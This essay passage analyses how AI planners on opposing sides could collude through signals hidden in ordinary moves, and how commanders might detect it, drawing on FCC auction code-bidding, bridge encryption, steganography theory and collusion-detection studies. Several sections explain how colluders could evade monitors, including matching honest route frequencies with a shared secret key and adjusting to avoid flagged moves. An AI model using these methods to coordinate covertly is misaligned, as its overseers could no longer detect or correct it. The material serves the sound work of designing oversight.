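In these results, models from the same family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups, so two armies with different suppliers would find it harder to coordinate. More reasoning didn't improve coordination. One model wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and often chose whatever came first in a shuffled list. Two planners with separate lists would not share a first item, although both can see the same bridge or crossroads.

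Aharon and colleagues also used a game that is closer to a contest over ground. Two players look at disks on a 9 × 9 board, and each assigns every disk to themselves or to the other player. If they agree on a disk, the player who gets it earns its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of that value. Two models from the GPT-oss family played the game. Both behaved most like a cooperative strategy that gives each disk to the nearest player, and the larger model left few disks in dispute. Planners could divide a valley in the same way without any code. A dispute in the board game hurts both players, whereas the two commanders want to contest the river bank. But if training rewards both planners for bringing patrols home unharmed, the planners' incentives are closer to those of the board game than the commanders' are.

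A receiver can also infer meaning by asking why the sender chose this move over the alternatives. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) describes how people do this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few restricted hints. If a player hints at a card's colour instead of its number, an experienced partner may infer something about another card from that choice. Such inferences depend on each player expecting the other to be helpful, and an enemy planner has much less reason to expect that.

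More recent evidence suggests that language models can develop shared meanings through repeated interaction. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the strongest pair, one model identified a private value from the other's choice among acceptable summaries 95% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. However, the two models earned a joint reward and were not rivals.

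Even a working code may do little to help AIs cooperate. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) tested open and implicit communication between language-model agents in several one-off games. Communication made no discernible difference to cooperation in the Snowdrift game, in which each player would like the other to do a shared job but would rather do it alone than leave it undone. It also helped cooperation less in the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, than in a game where both do best by cooperating. A player in a one-off game has little reason to believe a rival's promise. The planners in the valley meet every night and can punish a false signal, so these results probably understate how much a code could help them.

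### Drawing the move at random

The commander could choose the final move at random instead of letting the planner pick it. Suppose there are eight acceptable routes. A planner that picks freely among them can convey 3 bits. If the planner instead lists all eight and the commander draws one at random, the route the patrol takes carries no message from the planner.

Now suppose the northern planner lists only four of the eight routes and the commander draws one of those. Before seeing the patrol, the southern planner has at most log₂(8) = 3 bits of uncertainty about the route. Someone who knew the list would still have log₂(4) = 2 bits. Seeing the patrol therefore gives the southern planner up to 1 bit of information about which list the northern planner chose. The northern planner can send the full bit by choosing between two lists with no routes in common, one for "hold back" and one for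 "press on". Each route is on only one list, so the southern planner can read the message from whichever route the commander draws.

In general, if the planner lists m of N acceptable routes and the commander draws one, the planner can still send up to log₂(N/m) bits. Listing two routes out of eight allows 2 bits. N has to include every small variation that the commander would accept and the southern planner could detect. If there are 16 such variations and four go through the orchard, the planner can list only those four. Whichever one the commander draws, the patrol goes to the orchard and the planner has sent 2 bits.

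The draw therefore works best when the list is complete, and usually only the planner has the information to tell whether it is. A staff officer or a second planner could add missing routes. The planner must also fix its list before the draw, and the draw must be one it can't predict, such as a roll of ordinary dice. Otherwise, it could put a route of its choice in the winning position.

When the commander picks from the menu personally, the protection depends on how predictable the commander is. Suppose the planner always lists the same four equally good routes and controls only their order. If the commander takes the top one 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, the planner can put its chosen route at the top. This is the same as a 30% replacement rate, so 0.64 bits get through. If the commander always takes the top route, all 2 bits get through.

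Choosing a route on merit doesn't stop the planner from signalling, because the planner has the same maps as the commander and has already scored the routes. It can list one good route with three slightly worse ones and expect a sensible commander to choose the good one. The commander's pick protects against signalling when it depends on something the planner doesn't know, such as a report from another source, or when it is random.

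Choosing a route at random sacrifices nothing when the routes are equally good, and it makes patrols harder to ambush. When the routes are unequal, the loss can be considerable. If four routes are worth 8, 7, 6 and 5 points to the northern side, choosing among them with equal probability yields 6.5 points on average, 1.5 less than the best route. Choosing only between the top two reduces the loss to 0.5, but then whoever scores the routes, normally the planner, decides which two qualify.

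The commander could also use the draw on only some nights. Suppose the commander follows the planner's proposal 60% of the time and draws evenly from all four routes the other 40%. A quarter of the draws will land on the proposed route anyway, so the patrol takes a different one on 30% of nights. That cuts the capacity from 2 bits to 0.64. If the planner is honest and always proposes the best route, the patrol loses 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 points a night on average. That loss seems reasonable if the commander has real grounds for suspicion, but high as a nightly precaution.

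A random draw is less effective against coordination that needs no message. For example, if the planner never lists the river bank as a place to patrol, the draw can't select it.

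## Whether a reviewer can recognise a signal in a single plausible move

Drawing routes at random weakens signals without anyone having to find them, but the northern side loses some good routes when the planner is honest. It would lose fewer if the commander vetoed only the moves that carry a signal. To do this, the commander would have to recognise a signal in a single proposal that comes with sensible reasons, before the patrol leaves.

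### What one move can prove

A move is evidence of signalling only if a signalling planner is likelier to make it than an honest one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the exact relation:

P(signalling | move) / P(honest | move) = P(signalling) / P(honest) × P(move | signalling) / P(move | honest).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 should make the commander more suspicious, and a ratio of 1 should leave the commander's level of suspicion unchanged.

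Suppose the commander thinks there is a 1% chance that the planner is signalling. With four equally good routes, an honest planner that picks at random takes the orchard a quarter of the time, and so does a signalling planner with four equally common messages. The orchard proposal is equally likely either way (a likelihood ratio of 1), so the commander should still put the chance at 1% after seeing it. Studying the map longer or calling in a more experienced officer won't help, because an honest planner could have made the same proposal for the same reasons.

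The commander knows which secrets the planner could be sending. If the guns move tomorrow, the planner might propose the orchard to signal that. But under a different code, the road or the ridge would signal it, and the commander can't work out the code from a single night.

Honest planners may have habits, which give the commander slightly more evidence. Suppose an honest planner takes the ridge on 70% of nights and each of the other three routes on 10%, while a signalling planner takes all four equally often. An orchard patrol is then 0.25 / 0.10 = 2.5 times as likely to come from a signalling planner as from an honest one, so the commander's suspicion rises from 1% to about 2.5%. A more careful signalling planner could choose its code so that it took each route as often as an honest planner would. It could then send at most 1.36 bits a night instead of 2, but no single route would raise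 the commander's suspicion.

### When signals are rare

Even a reviewer with some skill at spotting signals will raise mostly false alarms if signals are rare. The share of all reviewed moves that really contain a signal is the base rate. Suppose it is 1%, and the reviewer flags 60% of the moves that carry a signal and 5% of the innocent ones. Out of 10,000 moves, the reviewer would get these results:

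| | Signal | No signal | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 60 | 495 | 555 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,405 | 9,445 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 60 of the 555 flags are right, or about 11%. If the reviewer vetoes every flagged move, the side loses about eight innocent moves for each signal it stops, and 40 signals still get through. For half of the flags to be right, the reviewer would have to flag only about 0.6% of innocent moves instead of 5%. But with a base rate of 10%, the same reviewer's flags would be right 57% of the time, so a flag is much more likely to be right when there are already good grounds to suspect the planner.

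These figures are only an illustration, and 60% is generous for moves like the orchard patrol. If signalling and innocent moves look the same, the reviewer will flag both equally often and only 1% of the flags will be right.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what the reviewer does about a flag. An 11% chance of being right is far too low to justify scrapping a planner. But if each flagged route has an equally good substitute and the commander has the authority to order it, a false alarm does almost no harm, and swapping all 555 flagged routes would be reasonable.

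### A code in the last three digits

Companies bidding for radio spectrum in the United States once hid messages in otherwise ordinary bids. Between August 1996 and January 1997, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctioned 1,479 mobile phone licences. It divided the country into 493 numbered markets and offered three licences in each, on frequency blocks called D, E and F. Bidding stayed open on every licence until a round passed with no new bids. After each round, the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name.

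Bidders in the FCC's spectrum auctions could offer any whole number of dollars above a minimum. Since bids often ran into the millions, the last three digits barely changed the price. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how some companies used those digits to name a market.

In one contest, USWest and McLeod were bidding for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod's $287,000 had been the high bid since round 24. McLeod took Waterloo back for $345,000 and then bid for Rochester again. In round 64, USWest bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, another Iowa market that McLeod had been holding, and raised its bid for Rochester to $1,059,000. McLeod took Marshalltown back for $69,000 but let USWest have Rochester. During the dispute, USWest had also bid against McLeod in three other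 Iowa markets.

McLeod could tell from the 378 which licence USWest wanted it to leave alone. The two companies didn't need to agree on a code beforehand, because both had the FCC's list of market numbers.

Omnipoint used a variation against NextWave when both wanted Toledo, Ohio, which was market 444. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Omnipoint Corp.; United States v. 21st Century Bidding Corp* (1998) sets out the bids. In round 170, Omnipoint bid $513,444 for Lancaster and $67,444 for Salisbury, then withdrew both bids. In the next round it bid $1,000 less for each. NextWave outbid it for both and stopped bidding for Toledo, and nobody bid on any of the three licences again. According to the Department, NextWave would have paid more for Toledo but accepted what it understood as an offer to divide the licences.

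### Retaliation without a code

A company could make the same threat with an ordinary bid. NorthCoast and NextWave bid against each other for Canton, Ohio, in rounds 158 to 160. In round 161, NorthCoast bid $1,339,011 for Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where NextWave's $1,217,000 had been the high bid since round 56. NextWave had to bid $1,473,000 to regain the high bid. NorthCoast then bid $947,011 for Canton and won it.

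NorthCoast ended many of its bids in 011 as a kind of signature, so the digits were not a code for Canton or any other market. NextWave could understand the threat from the timing and from NorthCoast's earlier lack of interest in Harrisburg.

Cramton and Schwartz used a computer program to search all 23,157 bids for ones like this. It flagged a bid if the bidder had not bid in that market for ten rounds, had just lost its high bid on another licence to the company it was now outbidding, and was still trying to win that other licence. The program flagged 1,397 candidates in rounds 10 to 40, so the researchers looked for uncoded retaliation only after round 40, which left 559 candidates to check by hand. They confirmed 37 bouts of retaliation, 23 with coded bids and 14 without. A bout could include several bids in several markets, so more than 37 of the 559 candidates may have been genuine.

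Cramton and Schwartz relied on judgement in the hand check. They treated a single uncoded bid that worked at once as a coincidence if the bidder had shown some earlier interest in the market. They acknowledge that this may be their most serious omission, because it leaves out the cases where signalling worked fastest. A reviewer who waits for strong evidence may miss the same kind of case, because one unremarkable move may be enough to send an effective signal.

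The code made little difference to the results. The retaliating company won the licence it wanted within five rounds in 12 of the 23 coded bouts and in 7 of the 14 uncoded ones. The samples are small, and the researchers left out companies that retaliated once without success and gave up. Still, the similar success rates suggest that rivals often understood a plain bid well enough.

### What the signalling companies paid

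Cramton and Schwartz identify six of the 153 registered bidders as regular signallers. These six won 476 licences, which made up about 40% of the spectrum, weighted by the population covered. They paid about $2.50 per person covered on the D and E blocks, while the other bidders paid $4.34.

The price gap between signalling companies and the rest overstates what signalling could have achieved. Sprint, which did not signal, paid unusually high prices, and excluding it lowers the average for non-signalling companies to $3.58. After adjusting for Sprint and for differences between markets, the researchers estimate about $3.06 for signalling companies and $4.41 for the rest. On the F block, which had more competition, the two groups paid almost the same before adjustment ($1.67 and $1.65).

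When Cramton and Schwartz looked only at the licences that companies won after retaliating, their two statistical estimates of lost revenue were small, at $12.3 million and $17.5 million in an auction that raised over $2 billion. They suggest these estimates may be too low because companies retaliated over the most fiercely contested licences, which would have been expensive anyway, and because the threat of retaliation may have kept prices down even where nobody carried it out. Both explanations are plausible, but the six companies may also have paid less for other reasons, so the price gap is weak evidence of how much damage signalling did.

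The researchers also caution that their evidence is circumstantial and the apparent signals may be coincidences, and they make no claim about what any bidder meant. A commander has half of the record and perhaps a few minutes, while the researchers had every company's bids and as much time as they wanted to study them.

### Why the code was easier to condemn

An honest bidder who chose the last three digits at random would end a bid in 378 once in 1,000 times. USWest did it repeatedly while competing for market 378, in bids against its rival for that market. The digits had no other purpose, so there was no innocent explanation to weigh against the suspicious one, and the likelihood ratio in favour of a signal was very large.

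Some market numbers were harder to spot in a bid. Market 1 was Aberdeen, South Dakota, but Cramton and Schwartz ignored 1,551 bids that ended in 1 because bidders often added a dollar to beat a rival who might offer the same round sum. A bidder who had used that ending to signal Aberdeen would have been very hard to notice.

An honest bidder could easily make a plain bid for Harrisburg, so the ratio is much closer to 1. The Department of Justice lists several reasons for bidding on a licence: the company may have wanted the licence all along and held back, changed its strategy, spotted a bargain, or needed to bid somewhere to keep its right to bid later. It may also have meant to raise a rival's costs or to send a message.

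This ambiguity can also confuse the company meant to receive the message. The Department argues that Omnipoint added market numbers because its rivals might otherwise misread its bids. A planner that makes its signal clearer to its partner may also make it clearer to a human reviewer. However, two planners built on similar models might both understand a subtle signal that their reviewers miss.

The companies that received these signals also had reason to expose them. Mercury had used coded bids in Amarillo to push High Plains out of Lubbock. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, mention that High Plains asked the FCC to disqualify Mercury for code bidding. A planner that benefits from collusion has no such reason to report its partner.

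In November 1998, the Department of Justice sued Omnipoint, Mercury and 21st Century, which had all used coded bids. Joel Klein, who headed its antitrust division, said the invitations in those bids were just as clear as ones "made in person or by phone" in the department's *Justice Department Sues Three Firms Over FCC Auction Practices* (1998). All three companies settled without acknowledging or denying guilt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Settles PCS Bid-Rigging Cases* (1998), so the evidence was not tested at trial.

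Omnipoint's settlement barred its bids from including any number, letter or code that identified a licence. It also barred agreements to divide licences, but the Department would first have to prove an agreement existed before it could enforce that against plain bids. NorthCoast, which retaliated five times without a code, was not sued. USWest was not sued either, although it had used a code.

Some companies may have adjusted their methods to avoid attention. AT&T used a coded bid early in the auction, then retaliated three more times without a code. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that a company of its size had a lot to lose if the FCC noticed. A planner that had learned which moves its commander flagged could adjust in the same way.

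### Fewer bids and hidden names

The FCC later stopped bidders from typing in their own amounts. In two of the large auctions that followed, it offered a menu of nine bids for each licence, starting at the minimum and rising in steps of roughly 10%. A choice among nine amounts can still carry log₂(9), or about 3.2 bits. Naming one of 493 markets takes about 9 bits, so a bidder would need at least three bids to do what USWest had done with one. Choosing anything above the minimum also costs money.

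The menu also helped anyone watching, because a higher bid is much easier to notice when nearly every honest bidder picks the lowest amount. Bajari and Yeo compare four auctions, although not the one from 1996–97. In an auction that began in 1995, before the menus, only 51% of bids were at the minimum, compared with almost 99% in the two auctions with nine-bid menus and 98.5% in the 2006 auction. The 2006 figure means that the amounts had an entropy of at most about 0.16 bits per bid, far below the possible 3.2.

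The menu still let bidders choose where to bid, which was enough for plain retaliation. In the 2006 auction, T-Mobile held the high bid for Hawaii from round 55 until Cavalier Wireless outbid it. In round 117, T-Mobile took Hawaii back and also bid for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had been the high bidder since round 62. This was T-Mobile's only bid for Columbia. Cavalier took Columbia back in the next round and made no further bids for Hawaii.

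In 2008, the FCC went further and hid the bidders' names until the auction ended. It also cut the menu to one or three amounts. A company that lost its high bid could no longer be sure whom to punish. Bajari and Yeo searched for retaliation in the 2006 and 2008 auctions under several definitions:

| | 2006, names visible | 2008, names hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total bids | 16,197 | 36,418 |
| Bouts, loosest definition | 317 | 275 |
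| Bouts, strictest definition | 38 | 17 |
| Strictest definition, bouts per 1,000 bids | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The fall is large, especially since the 2008 auction had more than twice as many bids. But Bajari and Yeo warn that their comparison is only descriptive. The licences, the companies and the opening prices also changed between auctions. Bidders may have found subtler ways to collude, or they may never have colluded. Some of the 17 bouts in 2008 were probably coincidences, since the companies could not see whom they were outbidding. If so, honest bidding can produce the pattern even under the strictest definition.

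Neither remedy would be easy to apply in the valley. No regulator can limit both armies to the same short list of patrols, and hiding names would achieve nothing because each army has only one enemy.

### Signals between bridge partners

Passing information through legal moves is part of contract bridge. Two partners play against two opponents, and nobody may tell a partner what cards they hold. But a player who can't win a round often has several cards that would do equally well, and can send a message by choosing among them. Under one common agreement, playing a high card and then a lower one shows an even number of cards in that suit. Opponents are entitled to know what the agreement means, so they can read the signal too.

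Encryption removes that safeguard. The American Contract Bridge League's guide to permitted methods (ACBL, 2025) defines an encrypted signal as one in which the order of the cards depends on information known only to the defenders, the pair trying to defeat the contract. In the bridge forum discussion *ACBL Is this a legal agreement?*, a player posting as Rik gives the example of a defender who signals the true number of cards (odd or even) when holding a particular ace and the opposite when not holding it.

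The other defender can read the message if they can work out who has the ace. An opponent who knows the rule, but thinks the ace is equally likely to be in either defender's hand, can't read the card because a high card is just as likely to mean "odd" as "even". *The Advent of Cryptology in the Game of Bridge* (Winkler, 1983) made the connection with cryptography in an academic journal.

The commander in the valley could face the same difficulty even after discovering a code. If the orchard means "hold back" on some nights and "press on" on others, depending on a key that both planners know, the commander would need to know the key as well as the code. The planners could take the key from their shared training, or from a detail of earlier patrols that the commander would not think to check.

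The League bans encrypted signals in its two most restrictive sets of rules, which apply to events for less experienced players. ACBL (2012) also refused to approve them. The current rules for those events also limit other signals in ways that resemble the FCC's menus. After the first discard, players may use only simple high-to-low or low-to-high signals, and they may not give special meanings to particular cards such as the 2, 4 or 6. The League can also forbid a pair to use a method if they can't play it at an even pace, which matters because a pause can give information too. According to Rik, the laws of bridge don't prohibit encrypted signals, but many national organisations do.

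These rules apply to what the partners have agreed, because officials can rarely tell from one card whether it was an encrypted signal. Officials can question the players and compare their answers, but a commander can question only one of the two planners, and a colluding planner may give a false answer. Bridge partners also share a goal and can choose their code before the game. Bridge is therefore evidence of how well a prepared code can hide in legal moves, but it is weak evidence of whether rival planners would develop one.

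### The missing experiment

No controlled study appears to have measured how well people recognise a signal in a single move. The spectrum researchers judged real bids without knowing for certain which were signals, so their work gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. Motwani and colleagues tested hidden messages in written text, where odd wording can reveal a message.

A suitable test would show officers a mixture of patrols from honest and signalling planners and ask them to pick out the signals. The researchers would need to report how many innocent patrols the officers flagged as well as how many signals they caught. They could also vary how far a planner has to depart from its best patrol to send a signal. When all the routes are equally good and both kinds of planner use them equally often, officers should do no better than chance, however skilled they are. Skill should matter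 more when the planner has to choose a slightly worse route or add an unnecessary detail to signal, but nobody has measured how much.

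## Whether a long record of moves reveals the pattern

The northern commander can learn almost nothing about the planner from one patrol through the orchard, but also has a record of every earlier patrol. If a signalling planner uses the four routes a little less evenly than an honest one would, each night adds some evidence, which can become strong after enough nights. Counts of past price quotes exposed dealers on the NASDAQ stock market in this way, by showing that they hardly ever quoted some shares in odd eighths of a dollar.

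Suppose an honest planner takes each route on 25% of nights. A signalling planner takes the orchard on 40% and each of the others on 20%, because the orchard stands for its commonest message. An orchard patrol is then 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6 times as likely to come from the signalling planner, and a patrol on any other route is 0.20 / 0.25 = 0.8 times as likely. If the nights are independent, the commander can multiply these ratios together or add up their logarithms. In base 2, each bit of evidence doubles the odds that the planner is signalling. An orchard night adds 0.68 bits and any other night subtracts 0.32. When the planner really is signalling, the average is

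0.4 × log₂(1.6) + 0.6 × log₂(0.8) ≈ 0.078 bits per night.

Odds of 20 to 1 require log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits, which takes some 55 nights.

Luck matters a lot over a period that short. Out of 55 nights, 22 orchard patrols give evidence of roughly 20 to 1. A commander who raises the alarm at 22 would accuse about 1% of honest planners but catch only about 55% of signalling ones. More demanding aims take longer:

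| What the commander wants | Approximate nights |
| --- | --- |
| Evidence of 20 to 1, on average | 55 |
| The same, without knowing which route the planner favours | Up to 80 |
| Odds of 20 to 1, starting from a 1% suspicion | 140 |
| A test that catches 95% of signalling planners and accuses 1% of honest ones | 150 |

A planner that uses the routes in these proportions can send up to 1.92 bits a night. Over 55 nights that comes to about 105 bits, enough to send ten positions on a grid of 1,024 squares, so much of the harm could happen before the alarm.

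These figures also assume that the commander knows both patterns. The commander loses little by not knowing which route the signalling planner favours, because there are only four candidates and testing them all together uses up at most 2 bits of evidence. Not knowing the honest pattern is much worse. If good cover would lead an honest planner to the orchard on 40% of nights, a commander who expects 25% will grow steadily more certain that the honest planner is signalling. The commander could estimate the honest pattern from patrols that staff officers planned before the AI system arrived, or from a second planner's proposals for the same nights. Either estimate will go out of date as the seasons and the enemy's habits change.

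### When the frequencies match

The commander's task has a standard form in the study of hidden messages. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, imagines two prisoners who exchange letters that a warden reads. The warden has to decide whether the letters come from the distribution of innocent letters, C, or from the distribution of letters with something hidden in them, S. The measure of how well anyone can do this is the relative entropy,

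D(C‖S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂(P_C(x) / P_S(x)).

For the patrols, the figure is 0.072 bits a night, averaged over an honest planner's nights. The earlier figure of 0.078 was averaged over a signalling planner's nights. By Stein's lemma, if the commander fixes the rate of false alarms, the chance of missing a signalling planner eventually halves about every 14 nights.

If the two distributions are identical, D is zero and every likelihood ratio is 1. The commander then learns no more about whether the AIs are colluding from a thousand nights of moves than from one. Cachin calls such a system perfectly secure.

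The planners can use all four routes equally often without sending any less information. Suppose they share a secret random number from 0 to 3 for each night. The northern planner looks up the route for its message, then moves that many places down the list, returning to the top when it reaches the end. The southern planner counts back the same number of places to recover the message. The four messages are still sent on 40, 20, 20 and 20% of nights, but each route now appears on 25% of nights.

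Cachin uses the same idea to hide a message in random-looking text, then points out that no warden would let prisoners exchange random-looking text. Commanders are worse off than the warden, because they want their patrols to look random to avoid ambushes.

The planners need a source for the secret number, which separately built rivals may not have. Without one, they can still match the honest frequencies if they happen to send each message equally often. They would also have to match everything else the commander can count, such as how often the ridge follows the road and how the routes change in bad weather. Cachin allows for outside events by comparing the two distributions under the same conditions, and warns that the approach depends on how accurately the model describes real data.

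Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, applies this theory to AI systems that belong to different organisations. No organisation can inspect another's models, so a detector has to work from visible behaviour. If a detector accuses innocent systems at a rate α, the rate at which it catches colluding ones is at most

α + √(ε/2),

where ε is the relative entropy in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats). One night's patrol in the example gives about 0.05 nats, so no test of a single night can beat its own false alarm rate by more than 16 percentage points. The ceiling rises as nights accumulate. By the same formula, colluders that keep the total below 0.005 nats hold every possible detector to within 5 points of guessing.

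The paper also argues that sending more information generally pushes behaviour further from the honest pattern, so fast signalling should be detectable even if slow signalling is not. This helps little in the valley, where a planner can send 2 bits a night by choosing among four equally good routes, without departing from the honest pattern at all. It helps more when an honest planner has strong habits, because a signalling planner that copies them can send less information.

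Ghanem proposes a detector that combines several kinds of evidence, including timing, the use of software tools and statistical links between one system's output and the outcome. The paper labels every figure in its results tables as a placeholder until someone runs the experiments. It therefore gives an upper limit and a design, but no evidence yet that the detector works.

### Linking one side's secrets to the other side's response

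A signal is useless unless the southern planner acts on it. So even if the northern planner hides the signal well among its routes, the southern planner's behaviour has to depend on information that only the northern side should know.

Suppose the north secretly schedules a raid for the following night on half of all nights. Both planners score well when soldiers come home unharmed, so the northern planner uses its patrol route to warn of raids, and the southern planner pulls troops back before they arrive. It gets this right 90% of the time:

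| | Southern troops forward | Southern troops pulled back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raid scheduled | 5% | 45% |
| No raid scheduled | 45% | 5% |

Raids happen on half of all nights, and the southern troops pull back on half of all nights, so neither looks odd by itself. The mutual information between the two is 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits a night. Someone who knew what to look for would reach odds of 20 to 1 that the two are linked in about eight nights, even if the routes showed no pattern.

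The northern commander can draw up this table if northern scouts see the southern positions clearly enough, but can't tell how the south knew about the raids. Southern scouts may have seen the north's preparations, or a spy or a careless radio operator may have given the raids away. To rule these out, someone would have to check the records of what the southern planner knew and proposed, and the south has those records.

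Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, look for a simpler link, the mutual information between the players' actions. They report that it detects varying levels of collusion in repeated Rock Paper Scissors, and they extend the method to poker. Two players who each throw at random leave no such link, so any link in that game is suspicious. The method is attractive for the valley because it uses only moves that both sides can see. But honest enemies also respond to each other. A good southern planner sends its patrols where the northern ones have been, so the two sides' moves may be strongly linked even without collusion.

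### Ranking suspects at the poker table

A different approach is to ask who benefits from each move. Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, start from the idea that colluders help each other at other players' expense, whatever method they use. Their system estimates how much each player can expect to win before and after every action. The effect of player k on player j is the sum of those changes over all of k's actions:

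C(j, k) = Σ [Vⱼ(after) − Vⱼ(before)].

In one of their examples, A's actions take 3 points from A, give B 8 and take 5 from C. B's actions give A 13, take 6 from B and take 7 from C. The pair's total effect on itself is −3 + 8 + 13 − 6 = 12. A second score, which compares how each treats its partner with how it treats everyone else, is 33 for this pair.

To test the scores, Mazrooei and colleagues built 14 poker-playing programs, seven strong and seven weak. Every group of three played a million hands of a shortened form of Texas Hold'em. One strong pair and one weak pair colluded, and each program in a pair valued its partner's winnings 90% as much as its own. Other programs were "accidental" colluders, which always played as if they were colluding with whoever sat on their left or right.

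Both pairs of genuine colluders ranked in the top four of the 91 possible pairs, under both scores and with two ways of estimating expected winnings. The weak pair lost money overall, so a search for suspicious profits would have missed it. But accidental colluders took the other top places, and one of those pairs came first under the second score. The researchers present the method as a way to decide whom to investigate, not as proof that any particular pair is colluding. Two cautious planners that avoid each other out of habit could score just as highly.

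The genuine pairs still stood out when the researchers used only 100,000 hands per group. At one patrol a night, 100,000 moves would take more than 270 years, although fast trading systems could make that many quickly. The method also needs the full history of each hand, including the private cards. An online poker company has this history because it deals the cards, but no one has the equivalent for a war.

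The valley also differs from poker, where the colluders' gains come from a third player. In the valley, both commanders can lose at once, so the system would need separate estimates of what each of them wants.

### Comparing the partner with an outsider

The most direct test so far is to change a message and see which systems react. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, reasons that if a message contains a code, the intended partner should respond to its exact wording, while an uninvolved system in the partner's place should respond only to its meaning.

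The experiment used a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, all running on the same language model. Each market lasted ten hours, and each seller could send the others one message an hour. In the markets with a code, one seller used the first letter of a remark to signal its partner, with S for "hold your price" and L for "lower your price." The remarks came from a script, so that their first letters had nothing to do with their meaning.

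After the markets closed, the experimenter took the partner's recorded input, had another model reword the last message without changing its meaning, and asked the partner's model to choose a price again. A fresh copy of the same model then did this in the partner's place, without the private instructions, memory and notes. For each of them, the test measures how far the probabilities of lowering, holding, raising or withdrawing the price change:

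L = ½ Σ |P(action | original) − P(action | reworded)|.

L is 0 if rewording makes no difference and 1 if the two sets of responses never overlap. The test result is L(partner) − L(outsider), corrected for random variation.

Each kind of market ran ten times. Two monitors, both based on a language model, also looked for collusion by reading the messages alone:

| Market | Gap | Flagged by monitor reading one seller | Flagged by monitor reading all sellers |
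| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No collusion | −0.015 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.012 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, openly stated intention | −0.100 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Private code | 0.590 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Private code and stated intention | 0.480 when they agree, 0.525 when they conflict | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The gap clearly separates the markets with a code from those without one, but neither monitor does. The monitor that read only the speaker's messages answered "no" in all 50 markets. The one that read everyone's messages flagged more markets without collusion than markets with only the code. These false alarms are partly understandable, because the sellers in the supposedly innocent markets talked openly about price floors without being told to. But the monitor also never identified the colluding pair.

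Denamganaï cautions that the results show the test can detect a code in use, but not that two AI systems would invent one. The experiment gave the partner a code and an instruction to use it, and in calibration the partner followed it in 35 of 36 hours. The colluders also didn't know about the test. If they had, they could have added a way to check that a message was genuine and ignored the edited ones.

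### Whether the test works on moves

The test, by design, misses any code carried by a message's meaning rather than its wording. If both listeners respond only to meaning, and the rewording preserves it, the gap is zero even if the pair is colluding. Denamganaï proves this and states it as a limitation of the test.

A patrol route falls into that blind spot because it has no wording to change. The original test might still catch a code in a small detail, such as whether the patrol left at 9:03 or 9:04, because an investigator can change the minute without changing anything the enemy should care about.

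To test the route itself, an investigator would have to replace the orchard with the road and see how the southern planner's proposal changes. An honest planner's proposal should change too, since the soldiers are now somewhere else, but comparing the southern planner with an uninvolved one still helps. If the uninvolved planner adjusts its patrol slightly and the southern planner pulls all its troops back, the difference needs explaining.

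This version would produce more false alarms than the original. The southern planner's memory may include an ambush in the orchard last month, which would be a good reason to react strongly. Removing that memory to create an outsider removes legitimate reasons like this one along with any code. Even in the simulated market, the outsider set its prices differently from the partner for reasons unrelated to the code. Rewording avoided most of this problem, because an honest seller has no reason to respond to a first letter.

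The result also depends on which model is the outsider. If two planners coordinate through a landmark that their shared training makes obvious, a fresh copy of the same model will find it too, and the gap will shrink. Denamganaï suggests adding an outsider from another provider. That may be essential for moves, because shared training is one of the more likely ways for rival planners to end up with a common code. Nobody appears to have tried the test on moves.

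### Looking inside the models

Another family of methods reads a model's activations, the intermediate results it computes on the way to an answer. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* trains simple classifiers on these and combines the results across a group of systems. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) presents a method that needs no labelled examples of collusion and instead looks for something in two colluding systems' activations that they share with no other system. On the main part of a collusion benchmark, across four openly available models, its advantage over guessing was 85% as large as that of the trained classifiers.

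Activations might reveal a plan that the moves don't show. In the benchmark, though, the experimenters privately told the systems to coordinate, which probably makes the plan easier to find than one that emerged in training. The newer method also works only for systems that share a model and a role, and rival armies may well use different models. Above all, the investigator needs access to both models, which enemies are very unlikely to give.

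### Getting at the joint record

Most of the better tests for collusion require a joint record of both sides' proposals, private information and executed moves. Neither commander will want to show the enemy their side's part of it, even though collusion hurts them both.

A neutral body could take both sets of logs, run the tests and report only what it found. In war, a leak from that body could make one side lose a battle, and it is hard to think of an institution that two enemies would trust that much. Each side would also benefit if the other stopped using a good planner, so either might doctor its logs to make the planners look guilty of colluding. A digital fingerprint of the logs, sent to the neutral body each night, would show whether anyone had altered the logs afterwards, but not whether they were true to begin with.

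A random sample of old records would be enough for the neutral body. In the raid example, the full joint record gives odds of 20 to 1 after about eight nights. With a random quarter of the nights, evidence builds up a quarter as fast, so reaching the same odds takes about 33 nights of fighting. If the two sides shared only records more than a month old, most of the plans in them would already be useless to the enemy. This might work in a long conflict, and it would be easier between companies that answer to the same regulator.

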